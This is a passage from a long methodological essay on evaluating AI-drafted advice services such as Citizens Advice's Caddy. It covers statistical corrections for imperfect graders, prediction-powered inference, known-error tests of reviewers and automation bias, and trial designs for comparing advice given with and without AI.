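Experts sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct or a correct answer as wrong. When few answers are wrong, the second mistake distorts the estimated error rate more, because there are many more correct answers to misjudge.

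A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests corrects for both. Let *s* be the share of wrong answers that graders mark wrong, and *a* the share of correct answers that they mark wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

true error rate = (observed error rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

To measure *s* and *a*, a senior panel identifies 100 wrong answers and 200 correct ones, and the graders mark all 300 without knowing the panel's verdicts. Suppose the graders catch 90 of the wrong answers and fail 4 of the correct ones, so *s* is 90% and *a* is 2%. The corrected rate is then (0.068 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 5.5%. As a check, if 545 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, the graders would mark about 491 of them wrong, plus about 189 of the 9,455 correct ones, which makes 680, or 6.8%.

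Without the correction, the network would have overstated its error rate by more than a percentage point. A service that used the same graders but got more than a sixth of its answers wrong would understate its error rate if it made no correction.

The correction adds uncertainty because *s* and *a* are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a variance formula for AI graders. Applying it here widens the interval to roughly 1.6% to 9.4%. The corrected rate is also sensitive to *a*. If graders failed 4% of correct answers instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 3.3%, and at 7% it would be negative.

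Impossible results like that do occur. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because one of the accuracy figures in the formula came from just three examples. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 100%. For 28 of them, the whole interval was above 100%, so chance doesn't explain the results. Errors like these are easy to spot, but a correction that wrongly turned 6.8% into 3% would look plausible.

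The formula requires graders who do better than guessing, and it assumes that *s* and *a* are the same for the answers in the sample as for those in the test. The second assumption is doubtful if the test answers contained blunt false statements and the errors in live answers are mostly omissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments after testing its AI classifier on 164, and lists constant accuracy as an assumption.

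### Using an AI grader on the rest

An AI grader could read all 10,000 answers overnight, but its verdicts would carry its own mistakes into the total. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small set of human verdicts to measure how far the AI's total is off and then subtracts the difference:

estimate = AI's error rate on the ungraded answers − (AI's error rate − experts' error rate on the graded ones).

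Suppose the AI grader reads every answer from an approved draft. On the 200 that the experts also graded, the verdicts are as follows.

| | Experts: wrong | Experts: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader: wrong | 9 | 2 |
| AI grader: correct | 3 | 186 |

The AI grader marked 11 of the 200 answers wrong, or 5.5%, while the experts marked 6% wrong, so the grader's rate was half a percentage point too low. It marked 507 of the other 7,800 wrong, or 6.5%, and adding the half point gives a corrected estimate of 7.0%. This is higher than the experts' 6% because the AI grader found a higher error rate in the other 7,800 than in the 200, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than average.

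The interval is now about 4.7% to 9.3%, or 4.5 points wide, compared with 6.7 points from the experts alone. Adding back the edited and rejected group at 10% puts the service's error rate at 7.6%, with an interval of 5.4% to 9.8%.

A less accurate AI grader can make the estimate less precise. If the grader had wrongly failed 11 correct answers instead of 2, the interval for approved drafts would be about 7.4 points wide, and the network would have done better to ignore the grader's results. As a rough guide, the method helps only if the AI grader disagrees with the experts on fewer answers than the experts find wrong. A grader that disagreed on 18% of answers, as Vals AI's did on 18% of criteria, would not help a service with a 6% error rate.

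A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the AI's verdicts less weight when they correlate poorly with the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that such methods reduce the number of expert grades needed by a fraction of about *R*², the square of the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. For the careful AI grader above, *R*² is 0.59, so about 80 expert grades would give as precise an estimate as 200 would without the AI's verdicts. But a sample of 80 would contain only about five wrong answers, which most people would consider too few to base a correction on.

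Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about the AI grader's accuracy, but they assume that the human-graded answers come from the same population as the rest and that the AI grader was fixed beforehand. The network would violate the first assumption if it sent the experts only the answers the AI had flagged. It would violate the second if developers adjusted the AI grader's instructions until it matched the experts on those 200 answers.

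Statisticians differ on which correction suits AI graders. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference gives a less variable estimate than the Rogan-Gladen formula when humans grade a random sample of the answers. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when the human-graded set has a different error rate from the answers under study, provided the AI grader's *s* and *a* have not changed. A service that draws a fresh random sample each quarter meets Chen's condition, so prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

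Reusing last year's expert grades is riskier than Lee's argument implies. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an AI grader mark two models' answers to biology questions. The difference *s* − *a*, on which the correction depends, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler applied the grader's accuracy figures from one model's answers to both, a corrected comparison ranked the weaker model ahead with high confidence. So if a service changes the model that writes its drafts, it needs new expert grades even if the AI grader stays the same.

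There is also a case for not using AI graders. Lee and colleagues tested seven on a public set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and none gave a corrected estimate more precise than one made directly from the same number of human verdicts. Their method has its largest advantage when about half the answers are wrong, but for an advice service with that many errors, reducing them is more urgent than narrowing the interval around the estimate.

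### Caddy's "100% accurate" answers

The bank of vetted answers that Citizens Advice was exploring for Caddy would remove the supervisor's check from some advice. Stanford Law School describes the goal as "100% accurate" answers and says Caddy might then become a chatbot for clients with basic legal questions. That would end the project's rule that clients always speak to a human. Pearson also told the SCVO session about plans to automate "consistently correct responses".

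Finding no errors in a set of checks can't establish 100% accuracy, but it does set an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*.

| Checks without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Wrong answers per 10,000 uses, at the limit |
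|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy therefore takes about 3,000 checks with no errors. If one error turns up, the total rises to about 4,700.

Each of the 3,000 checks must cover a separate occasion on which an adviser used a stored answer, and must judge the answer against that client's facts. If a bank holds 150 stored answers, experts could read them all in a few weeks, but this would not show how often a correct answer goes to the wrong client. For example, "You must ask within one month" is correct for most people who want to challenge a benefit decision, but it can be harmful to someone who was in hospital.

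The rule also assumes that checks catch every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The automatic check flagged none of 100 ordering conversations, which by the rule of three would put the fault rate below 3%, but those conversations contained 23 defects. Even graders who catch 90% of errors would need about 3,300 clean checks, instead of 3,000, to put the error rate below 0.1%.

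If a tenth of the invented network's answers came from the bank, it would take nine months to accumulate 3,000 uses, and experts would have to grade every one. UK benefit rates change each April, and any rule change restarts the count for the stored answers it affects. A new model restarts the count for the whole bank if the model chooses which answer to show. The claim is therefore realistic only for a few simple, very common questions whose rules seldom change.

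The other change Citizens Advice was exploring, letting experienced advisers approve drafts themselves, is easier to evaluate. The service can sample self-approved answers separately and compare their error rate with that of similar answers a supervisor approved. It should run this as a trial with advisers chosen at random from those who qualify, because volunteers may be the most careful advisers or just the most confident.

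### Sampling again

An estimate for April to June applies only to the model, rules and staff of those months. The network could grade about 25 answers a week instead of 300 at the end of each quarter, which takes the same amount of work and reveals a sudden failure sooner. It should also grade extra samples after any change likely to affect the error rate, such as a new model, a reorganised source website or a cut in supervisors' review time.

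Gradual change takes a long time to detect with small samples. With 300 graded answers a quarter, the error rate has to move by about four percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. After a year with no major change, the network can combine the four quarters, which narrows the margin of error to about 1.5 points either way. It should not combine quarters from before and after a new model, because the average would not reflect the error rate under either model.

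Graders may also grow stricter as they learn what to look for, or more lenient after months of mostly sound answers. A rise in accuracy like the one the Government Digital Service reports for GOV.UK Chat is good evidence of improvement only if the assessors applied the same standard throughout. The network can check whether its own graders' standard has changed by slipping 30 old answers into each quarter's pile, with the reference answers that were correct when the client asked. If graders now fail answers they passed in the spring, part of any apparent decline in accuracy comes from stricter grading.

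## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong drafts

In a *known-error test*, the evaluator gives reviewers drafts that experts have already judged correct or wrong, and the reviewers approve, edit or reject each one as they would at work. The miss rate is the share of wrong drafts they fail to catch, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts they reject. An edit to a wrong draft counts as a catch only if it removes the error. The test measures the miss rate more precisely than live work does because the evaluator chooses how many of the drafts are wrong.

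### Spotting errors and being quick to approve

The evaluator needs both rates, because a reviewer can lower her miss rate simply by rejecting more drafts. Signal detection separates her *sensitivity*, meaning how well she tells wrong drafts from correct ones, from her general readiness to approve. With *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false rejection rate,

sensitivity = *z*(1 − *m*) − *z*(*f*),

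readiness to approve = −½ × [*z*(1 − *m*) + *z*(*f*)].

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. The reviewers of the 200 drafts in the first section caught 60% of the wrong drafts and rejected 10% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53, and their readiness to approve is 0.51. The table compares four invented reviewers of the same 30 wrong and 170 correct drafts, one of whom has those rates.

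| Reviewer | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Errors missed | Good drafts rejected | Sensitivity | Readiness to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 10% | 12 | 17 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Trusting | 59% | 4% | 18 | 7 | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Suspicious | 22% | 22% | 7 | 37 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| Not reading | 80% | 20% | 24 | 34 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The first three reviewers are equally good at telling drafts apart. If a manager asks the trusting reviewer to be stricter, she can become like the suspicious one, who catches 11 more errors but rejects 30 more good drafts. The fourth reviewer approves 80% of drafts at random, which is close to the original reviewer's acceptance rate of 82.5%, but stricter instructions would only make her reject more drafts, whether good or wrong.

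The formulas assume that how wrong a draft seems to reviewers follows a bell curve, with the same width for correct and wrong drafts, which is only roughly true. They also give an infinite score to anyone who catches every error, so evaluators usually add 0.5 to each count when the sample is small.

### Automation bias, underreliance and not knowing

A high miss rate doesn't prove automation bias, which means following a machine against one's own better judgement, because reviewers may not know the right answer themselves. A supervisor who has never heard of the rule on late requests will approve a draft that omits it, but she would have left it out of her own answer too. To separate the two causes, the evaluator needs a second group of reviewers who answer the same questions without drafts. If they do better than the reviewers who saw wrong drafts, the drafts caused some of the errors.

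The opposite fault is *underreliance*, failing to follow a machine's correct suggestion. In draft review it appears as false rejections, which harm clients when the reviewer replaces a correct draft with a worse answer.

### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a known-error test of 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor received 18 messages from patients with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

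- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately address each of the four errors in the AI-drafted patient messages, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one addressed all four. Five doctors flagged the child's ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted them.

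Between 35% and 45% of doctors sent each wrong draft without any edits, which is seven to nine people. So between four and eight doctors edited each wrong draft and left the error in. An evaluator who took any edit as a sign of careful checking would have counted those doctors as catching it. (Oncologists in a study described in the section on harm also sent replies that stayed close to the drafts.)

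Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. That is mildly encouraging, since an omission gives the reader nothing to notice. But the test included only four errors, and four others might have been much easier or harder to spot. All 20 doctors saw drafts, so we also don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

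Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant, because people tend to relax when a system is usually right. If so, reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as drafts improve. The residual error rate could still fall, because there would be fewer errors to miss.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot with adjustable accuracy

Gosciak and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025, with an unaided group for comparison. They recruited 125 caseworkers, with about four years' experience on average, from California non-profits that help people claim SNAP food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions from the set based on errors in real SNAP cases.

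The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. They prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could choose how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45. They looked for the most plausible wrong suggestion for each question, with help from SNAP experts. The third column below is a weighted average of the accuracy levels they assigned.

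| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| High quality (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

Suggestions at every quality level helped on average, but caseworkers in all three groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. The shortfall grew from 6 points with low-quality suggestions to 22 points with high-quality ones. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

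To isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants.

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

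A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 19.5 points overall, to slightly below chance. The paper's text gives the drop as 18 points, which matches its results for participants who passed an attention check. On easy questions, accuracy fell by 60%, or by 70% among those who passed the check. The text rounds this drop to "two-thirds", but the result is based on only four questions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes the same pattern in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

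Comparison with the unaided group separates errors caused by automation bias from those caused by not knowing the rule. On hard questions, 87% of answers were wrong after a wrong suggestion, but 78% were wrong without any suggestion, so the suggestion accounts for only about a tenth of those errors. On easy questions, 70% were wrong after a wrong suggestion and 25% without one, so the suggestion accounts for nearly two-thirds. Training in the rules would help with the hard questions, but on the easy ones most caseworkers already knew the answer and accepted the wrong suggestion anyway.

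We can calculate from the same table how accurate suggestions must be to improve caseworkers' accuracy. If a share *p* of suggestions is correct, caseworkers' expected accuracy on easy questions is 85.4*p* + 29.7(1 − *p*), which exceeds the unaided 75% only when *p* is above 81%. The threshold is 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. This assumes that a suggestion has the same effect whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, which is consistent with the researchers' regressions. Mediocre drafts could therefore improve accuracy considerably on unfamiliar subjects but reduce it on familiar ones.

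Gosciak and colleagues regard unused correct suggestions as a much larger problem than wrong ones that people followed. With a good chatbot, unused correct suggestions would account for more errors. If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 questions like these 35, caseworkers would get 23 wrong despite a correct suggestion and 12 wrong after an incorrect one. But the chatbot would not have caused the 23 errors, since caseworkers got even more of these questions wrong when working alone. About three of the 12 would not have occurred without the chatbot, and only those count as harm from the service if a client loses by them.

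Caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. However, over half of the caseworkers had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, and so little variation makes a relationship harder to detect. On average they reported using 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. A caseworker's past rate of agreement was a better predictor of whether she would agree next time than the chatbot's quality was. A manager could not have used agreement rates to distinguish a chatbot that was wrong on nearly half the questions from a perfect one.

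### How far the results carry to live work

Some features of these tests make review look harder than it is. Gosciak's team asked caseworkers not to look anything up, although 45% of them normally use Google more than once a day. The suggestions also lacked the policy quotations provided by the real chatbot on which the study was based. A supervisor with AdviserNet open and a few minutes to check should catch errors that these caseworkers could not.

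Other features of the tests make catching errors look easier. A caseworker who distrusted a suggestion could pick the next most plausible option, whereas a supervisor who distrusts a draft has to find the right answer. Errors were also common, at 22% of drafts in Biro's test and up to 47% of suggestions in Gosciak's. If vigilance falls when errors are rare, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors in a service whose drafts are 95% correct than they would in a test.

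Inattention could bias the results in either direction. In Gosciak's test, 37% of participants failed an attention check, a question halfway through that told them to select an answer they would not otherwise choose. The researchers kept their results, reasoning that caseworkers are distracted at work too. Accuracy hardly changes when these participants are excluded: it is 50% unaided and 59%, 76% and 77% with low, medium and high-quality suggestions.

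People also know when they are being tested, so they may read more carefully because someone is watching, or less carefully because no client will act on the answer. *Black Box Warning* cites a study from clinical practice in which automated heart-trace readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs. A quarter is much better than the two-thirds in Biro's test, but a heart trace contains the evidence needed to check the reading, which a draft with a missing rule lacks.

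Experienced reviewers are better at catching wrong suggestions, but not reliably enough to depend on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Citizens Advice should consider the drop among very experienced readers before it lets experienced advisers approve Caddy's drafts themselves.

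*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more favourable results for expert review. General cardiologists working with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, usually identified its invented details, and together they made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. That figure depends on what they noticed, and a test with planted errors would show how many they missed.

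In live use, reviewers can also ignore a draft. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it. A test that requires reviewers to judge every draft may therefore overstate their exposure to errors and miss many of the cases where they don't use a good draft.

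### Running a test without risk to clients

Nobody should plant errors in drafts for real clients, because reviewers will miss some of them. The test should run in a separate copy of the tool that cannot send anything to an adviser or client. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends this kind of isolation for AI that drafts replies to patients, partly to protect the data in the live record system.

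1. Experts choose past questions, remove identifying details, and write reference answers under the current rules. They invent cases for serious errors that seldom occur.
2. They prepare a correct and a wrong draft for each question, identical except for the error. Errors from the office's own graded samples are best, because they include the omissions its system actually makes.
3. Random assignment decides which reviewers see the correct draft, which see the wrong one, and which answer the question unaided. No reviewer gets the same question twice.
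4. Reviewers use their normal screen and sources and have the time they would have on an ordinary day. As in the mammogram test, the first drafts are all correct.
5. Experts score the final text, and afterwards show reviewers every error, so that nobody goes back to work believing a false rule.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one fact. Of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If an expert deletes the sentence on late requests but leaves "you may still have time if you were ill" further down, the draft is not clearly wrong, so the result means little. Someone other than the person who made the change should check each pair.

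The office could reduce the effect of being watched by mixing test questions into an ordinary week. A colleague poses as a trainee with an invented client, and the software shows the supervisor a prepared draft. Supervisors should agree to the tests in advance but not know which questions are tests. Each test takes up a supervisor's time while real clients wait, so a few a week is probably the limit.

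### How many wrong drafts a test needs

The precision of the miss rate depends on how many decisions reviewers make on wrong drafts. These are the 95% intervals for a team that misses 40% of wrong drafts.

| Decisions on wrong drafts | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22% to 61% |
| 50 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 200 | 33% to 47% |

About 100 decisions on wrong drafts is a sensible minimum for a team. Ten supervisors could reach that by each reviewing 50 drafts, ten of them wrong, over several weeks. The 40 correct drafts keep supervisors from expecting errors too often, and give 400 decisions for estimating how often they reject correct drafts.

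The table assumes that the decisions are independent, but some reviewers are more careful than others. If each reviewer makes *k* decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of decisions divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, 100 decisions are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. Some drafts will also fool nearly everyone, so the wrong drafts should come from a pool of at least 30 different errors. Biro's test included only four errors, so its sample was inadequate even though 80 decisions seems nearly enough.

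Ten wrong drafts are far too few to judge one supervisor. If she misses four, the 95% confidence interval for her miss rate runs from 17% to 69%. Managers should use the results to improve the review process, not to appraise supervisors. Using them in appraisals would also encourage supervisors to reject anything doubtful during a test.

Comparing two ways of reviewing takes even more decisions. An evaluator needs about 150 decisions on wrong drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 25%, and more if the decisions aren't independent. Gosciak and colleagues calculated from simulations that their experiment needed 120 participants with 45 questions each, assuming that suggestions would raise accuracy by ten points. Few advice offices could run a test this large alone, but a network with dozens of offices could.

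### What might help reviewers catch more

Links and quotations should make false statements easier to catch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and a quoted passage saves the reviewer from having to search for it. Gosciak and colleagues are testing whether quotations make caseworkers more accurate. They cite earlier research in which citations increased people's trust, but more trust helps only when the answer is right. Quotations also don't show what a draft leaves out, such as the rule on late requests.

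According to the same review, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Gosciak and colleagues did not test warnings, but they report that earlier studies found limited evidence that warnings work, and they caution that warnings might also reduce trust in correct suggestions. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify which drafts are wrong, so it is more likely to make a trusting reviewer suspicious than to improve her sensitivity. Confidence scores can fail because people and models often get the same questions wrong.

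How reviewers correct a draft also affects its accuracy. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Editing the draft directly was precise but took more work than telling the model what to change, which introduced errors. A service that lets reviewers instruct the model therefore needs someone to read the new version as carefully as the first.

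A second human reviewer would help less than if reviewers missed errors independently, because people tend to miss the same ones. If their misses were independent, two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors would both miss only 16%. In Biro's test, if 13 of the 20 doctors missed an error, two picked at random would both have missed it 41% of the time, and if 15 missed it, 55% of the time. Adding a second doctor would therefore have cut misses from about two-thirds to about half, provided that neither saw the other's verdict and any correction either made was kept. False rejections would also rise, from 10% to 19% if each reviewer independently rejects one good draft in ten.

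Automated checkers cost less, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which faults were planted in the actions of clinical AI agents. A rule-based checker caught 71%, a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% but passed all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, so a high overall catch rate can hide a kind of omission that the checker misses every time.

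Results on written text are weaker. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages, while two automated checkers flagged 43 and 36. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted, where guessing would give 50%.

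Detection improved when the model first listed the facts the note should contain and then checked for each one. The better of two such methods flagged 37% of notes with omissions and 6% of sound notes. If it did equally well on the 200 invented drafts, and all 30 errors were omissions, it would flag about 11 wrong drafts and 11 correct ones. These flags would help a supervisor decide which drafts to check, as long as she didn't treat the other 178 as safe. A human reviewer could do the same by writing down the points an answer needs before opening the draft. A known-error test could show whether this is worth the extra minute.

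Gosciak and colleagues also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility. Their results support this only where staff already know the answer. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22% to 68%, so withholding drafts for those questions could leave more clients with wrong advice unless a specialist answers instead.

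## Comparing the service with advice given without AI

Whether a service should keep its AI tool depends on what its clients would have got without it, and some would have got a late answer or none.

### Clients who get no answer

Suppose 1,000 people ring an invented advice line each week, and an AI tool lets the same staff answer more of them.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Callers answered | 600 | 750 |
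| Correct answers | 552 | 675 |
| Wrong answers | 48 (8%) | 75 (10%) |
| Callers with no answer | 400 | 250 |

With the AI service, 123 more callers got a correct answer and 27 more got a wrong one. Grading only the answered calls would show that the error rate rose by two percentage points, but not that more callers got correct answers. If getting no answer neither helps nor harms a caller, the AI service does more good overall unless a wrong answer does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good (123 / 27), as a mistake about an eviction deadline could.

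Some callers who get no answer ring back or find the right page on GOV.UK, but others miss their deadline. The evaluator therefore has to start from everyone who tried to get advice, count each person once even if they called several times, and follow up some of those who never got through. An answer should count as correct only if it arrived while the client could still use it.

The extra 150 callers may also ask different questions. If people with complicated debts used to hang up and now get through, the error rate can rise even though no individual client gets worse advice. Comparing error rates within each subject helps to separate a change in the mix of questions from a change in the quality of advice.

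### Before and after

Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from 10 minutes to 4 with Caddy, a drop of 60% (it says 50%). A before-and-after comparison can't establish that Caddy caused the drop, although it may well have. Offices tend to adopt a tool when they are struggling, and a bad month is often followed by a better one even without a new tool. Response times can also shift when benefit rules change in April, experienced volunteers leave, or staff in a pilot get more attention from managers.

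Comparison with a similar office that doesn't have the tool can help separate the tool's effect from other changes. Suppose an office's error rate falls from 12% in winter to 8% in summer after it introduces AI, while a similar office without AI goes from 11% to 8%. *Difference-in-differences*, one of the methods in the government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, subtracts the second fall from the first, so the estimated reduction due to the tool is one percentage point instead of four. This assumes that the two offices would have improved equally without AI. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more believable if their error rates moved together in the previous year.

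In the Colorado trial, adjudicators' work without the tool was also better than the work in the department's historical files, so comparing assisted work with those files would have overstated the tool's benefit.

### What to randomise

Random assignment deals with these problems because any other changes affect both groups. The guidance points out that AI tools suit it unusually well, since evaluators can control who has access and when. Evaluators still have to choose what to assign.

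Assigning individual questions requires the fewest graded answers. The software decides at random whether the tool drafts an answer or a supervisor writes one from scratch, so the same staff produce both. But staff learn from the tool. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. Clinicians who have learnt to avoid triggering the alerts no longer work as they would have without the tool, so a trial that switched it on and off between patients would understate its effect.

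Assigning advisers avoids this, but advisers without the tool may get hold of it. The Incubator for AI admits in *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, from June 2025, that members of its control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test. It suggests using a waitlist, so that people have less reason to borrow the tool because they will get it eventually, or assigning whole teams, so that people with and without the tool don't sit side by side. Usage logs for each account won't show directly that someone borrowed a laptop, but unusually heavy use of one account is a clue.

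The tool can also benefit the group without it, even if everyone follows the rules. If Caddy saves supervisors six minutes on each question from half the trainees, they reach the other half's questions sooner too. Waits then fall in both groups, so comparing the groups shows little gain. An evaluator can compare accuracy between advisers in one office, but to compare waiting times and unanswered calls, she needs offices that don't share supervisors or a phone queue.

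Few services will withhold a tool from half their offices indefinitely. They can instead introduce it to offices in random order, and an expansion like Caddy's, from six offices to over 40, is a good opportunity to do this. The analysis must then compare offices within the same month. In a staggered rollout, most unaided answers come early and most AI-assisted ones come late, so pooling answers from all months would again mix the tool's effect with other changes over time.

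If everyone already has access, the guidance suggests randomising encouragement, such as training and reminders. Suppose encouraged advisers use the tool for 70% of answers and have an error rate of 7.4%, while the others use it for 40% and have an error rate of 8%. The 0.6-point difference comes from an extra 30% of answers, so the tool cut the error rate by about 2 percentage points (0.6 / 0.3) on the answers where encouragement changed its use. This calculation fails if the training also taught advisers the benefit rules. The design also needs about 11 times as many graded answers as a trial in which one group always uses the tool and the other never does.

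### A tool that changes during the trial

Developers rarely leave a tool unchanged for three months. The Incubator suggests running a small, quick evaluation, evaluating only part of the tool, waiting until it changes less, or testing a "frozen snapshot" while development continues on another copy. The frozen snapshot is the best of these for an advice service. The model, its instructions and the search settings can stay fixed, but the source pages must be kept up to date because clients in the trial need the current rules.

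Penda treated the first month as an induction period. It adjusted the alerts and made the tool faster during February 2025, and the main analysis covers only visits from 1 March. With the tool, treatment errors were 4% lower in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% lower afterwards. But Penda also began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. The 13% therefore reflects both the improved tool and the coaching, so a clinic that only installed the software should expect a smaller reduction.

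### An expert or an ordinary adviser

The Incubator also asks whether it should compare a tool with an expert or with an average worker, and notes that no tool can beat the human if the human's work counts as 100%. The evaluator can solve this problem by separating the experts who set the standard from the people the tool is compared with. A panel of independent experts writes the reference answers and grades both the tool's answers and those of the comparison group, which is whoever would have advised the client. The comparison group therefore has its own error rate.

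For Caddy, the comparison group is trainees who message a busy supervisor. Suppose they are wrong 8% of the time without Caddy and 6% of the time with it, while specialists with an hour to spare are wrong 3% of the time. The decision to adopt Caddy should rest on the drop from 8% to 6%, because the trainees' advice is what clients actually had. The specialists' 3% still shows how much better the advice could be, and a manager might get more of that improvement by spending the same money on another supervisor.

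### Showing that advice is no worse

Many services want a tool for its speed and would be content if accuracy stayed the same. A trial that finds "no significant difference" doesn't show that it did. Suppose experts grade 300 answers in each group and find 8% wrong without AI and 10% wrong with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from 2.6 points better to 6.6 points worse with AI, so the trial was too small to rule out a serious deterioration.

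A *non-inferiority trial* is designed for this question, and the Incubator recommends considering one. The evaluator decides beforehand how much worse the AI service could be and still be acceptable, then tests whether the results rule out anything worse than that. The number of graded answers needed in each group, if answers are independent, is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *M*².

| Term | Meaning | Value here |
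|---|---|---|
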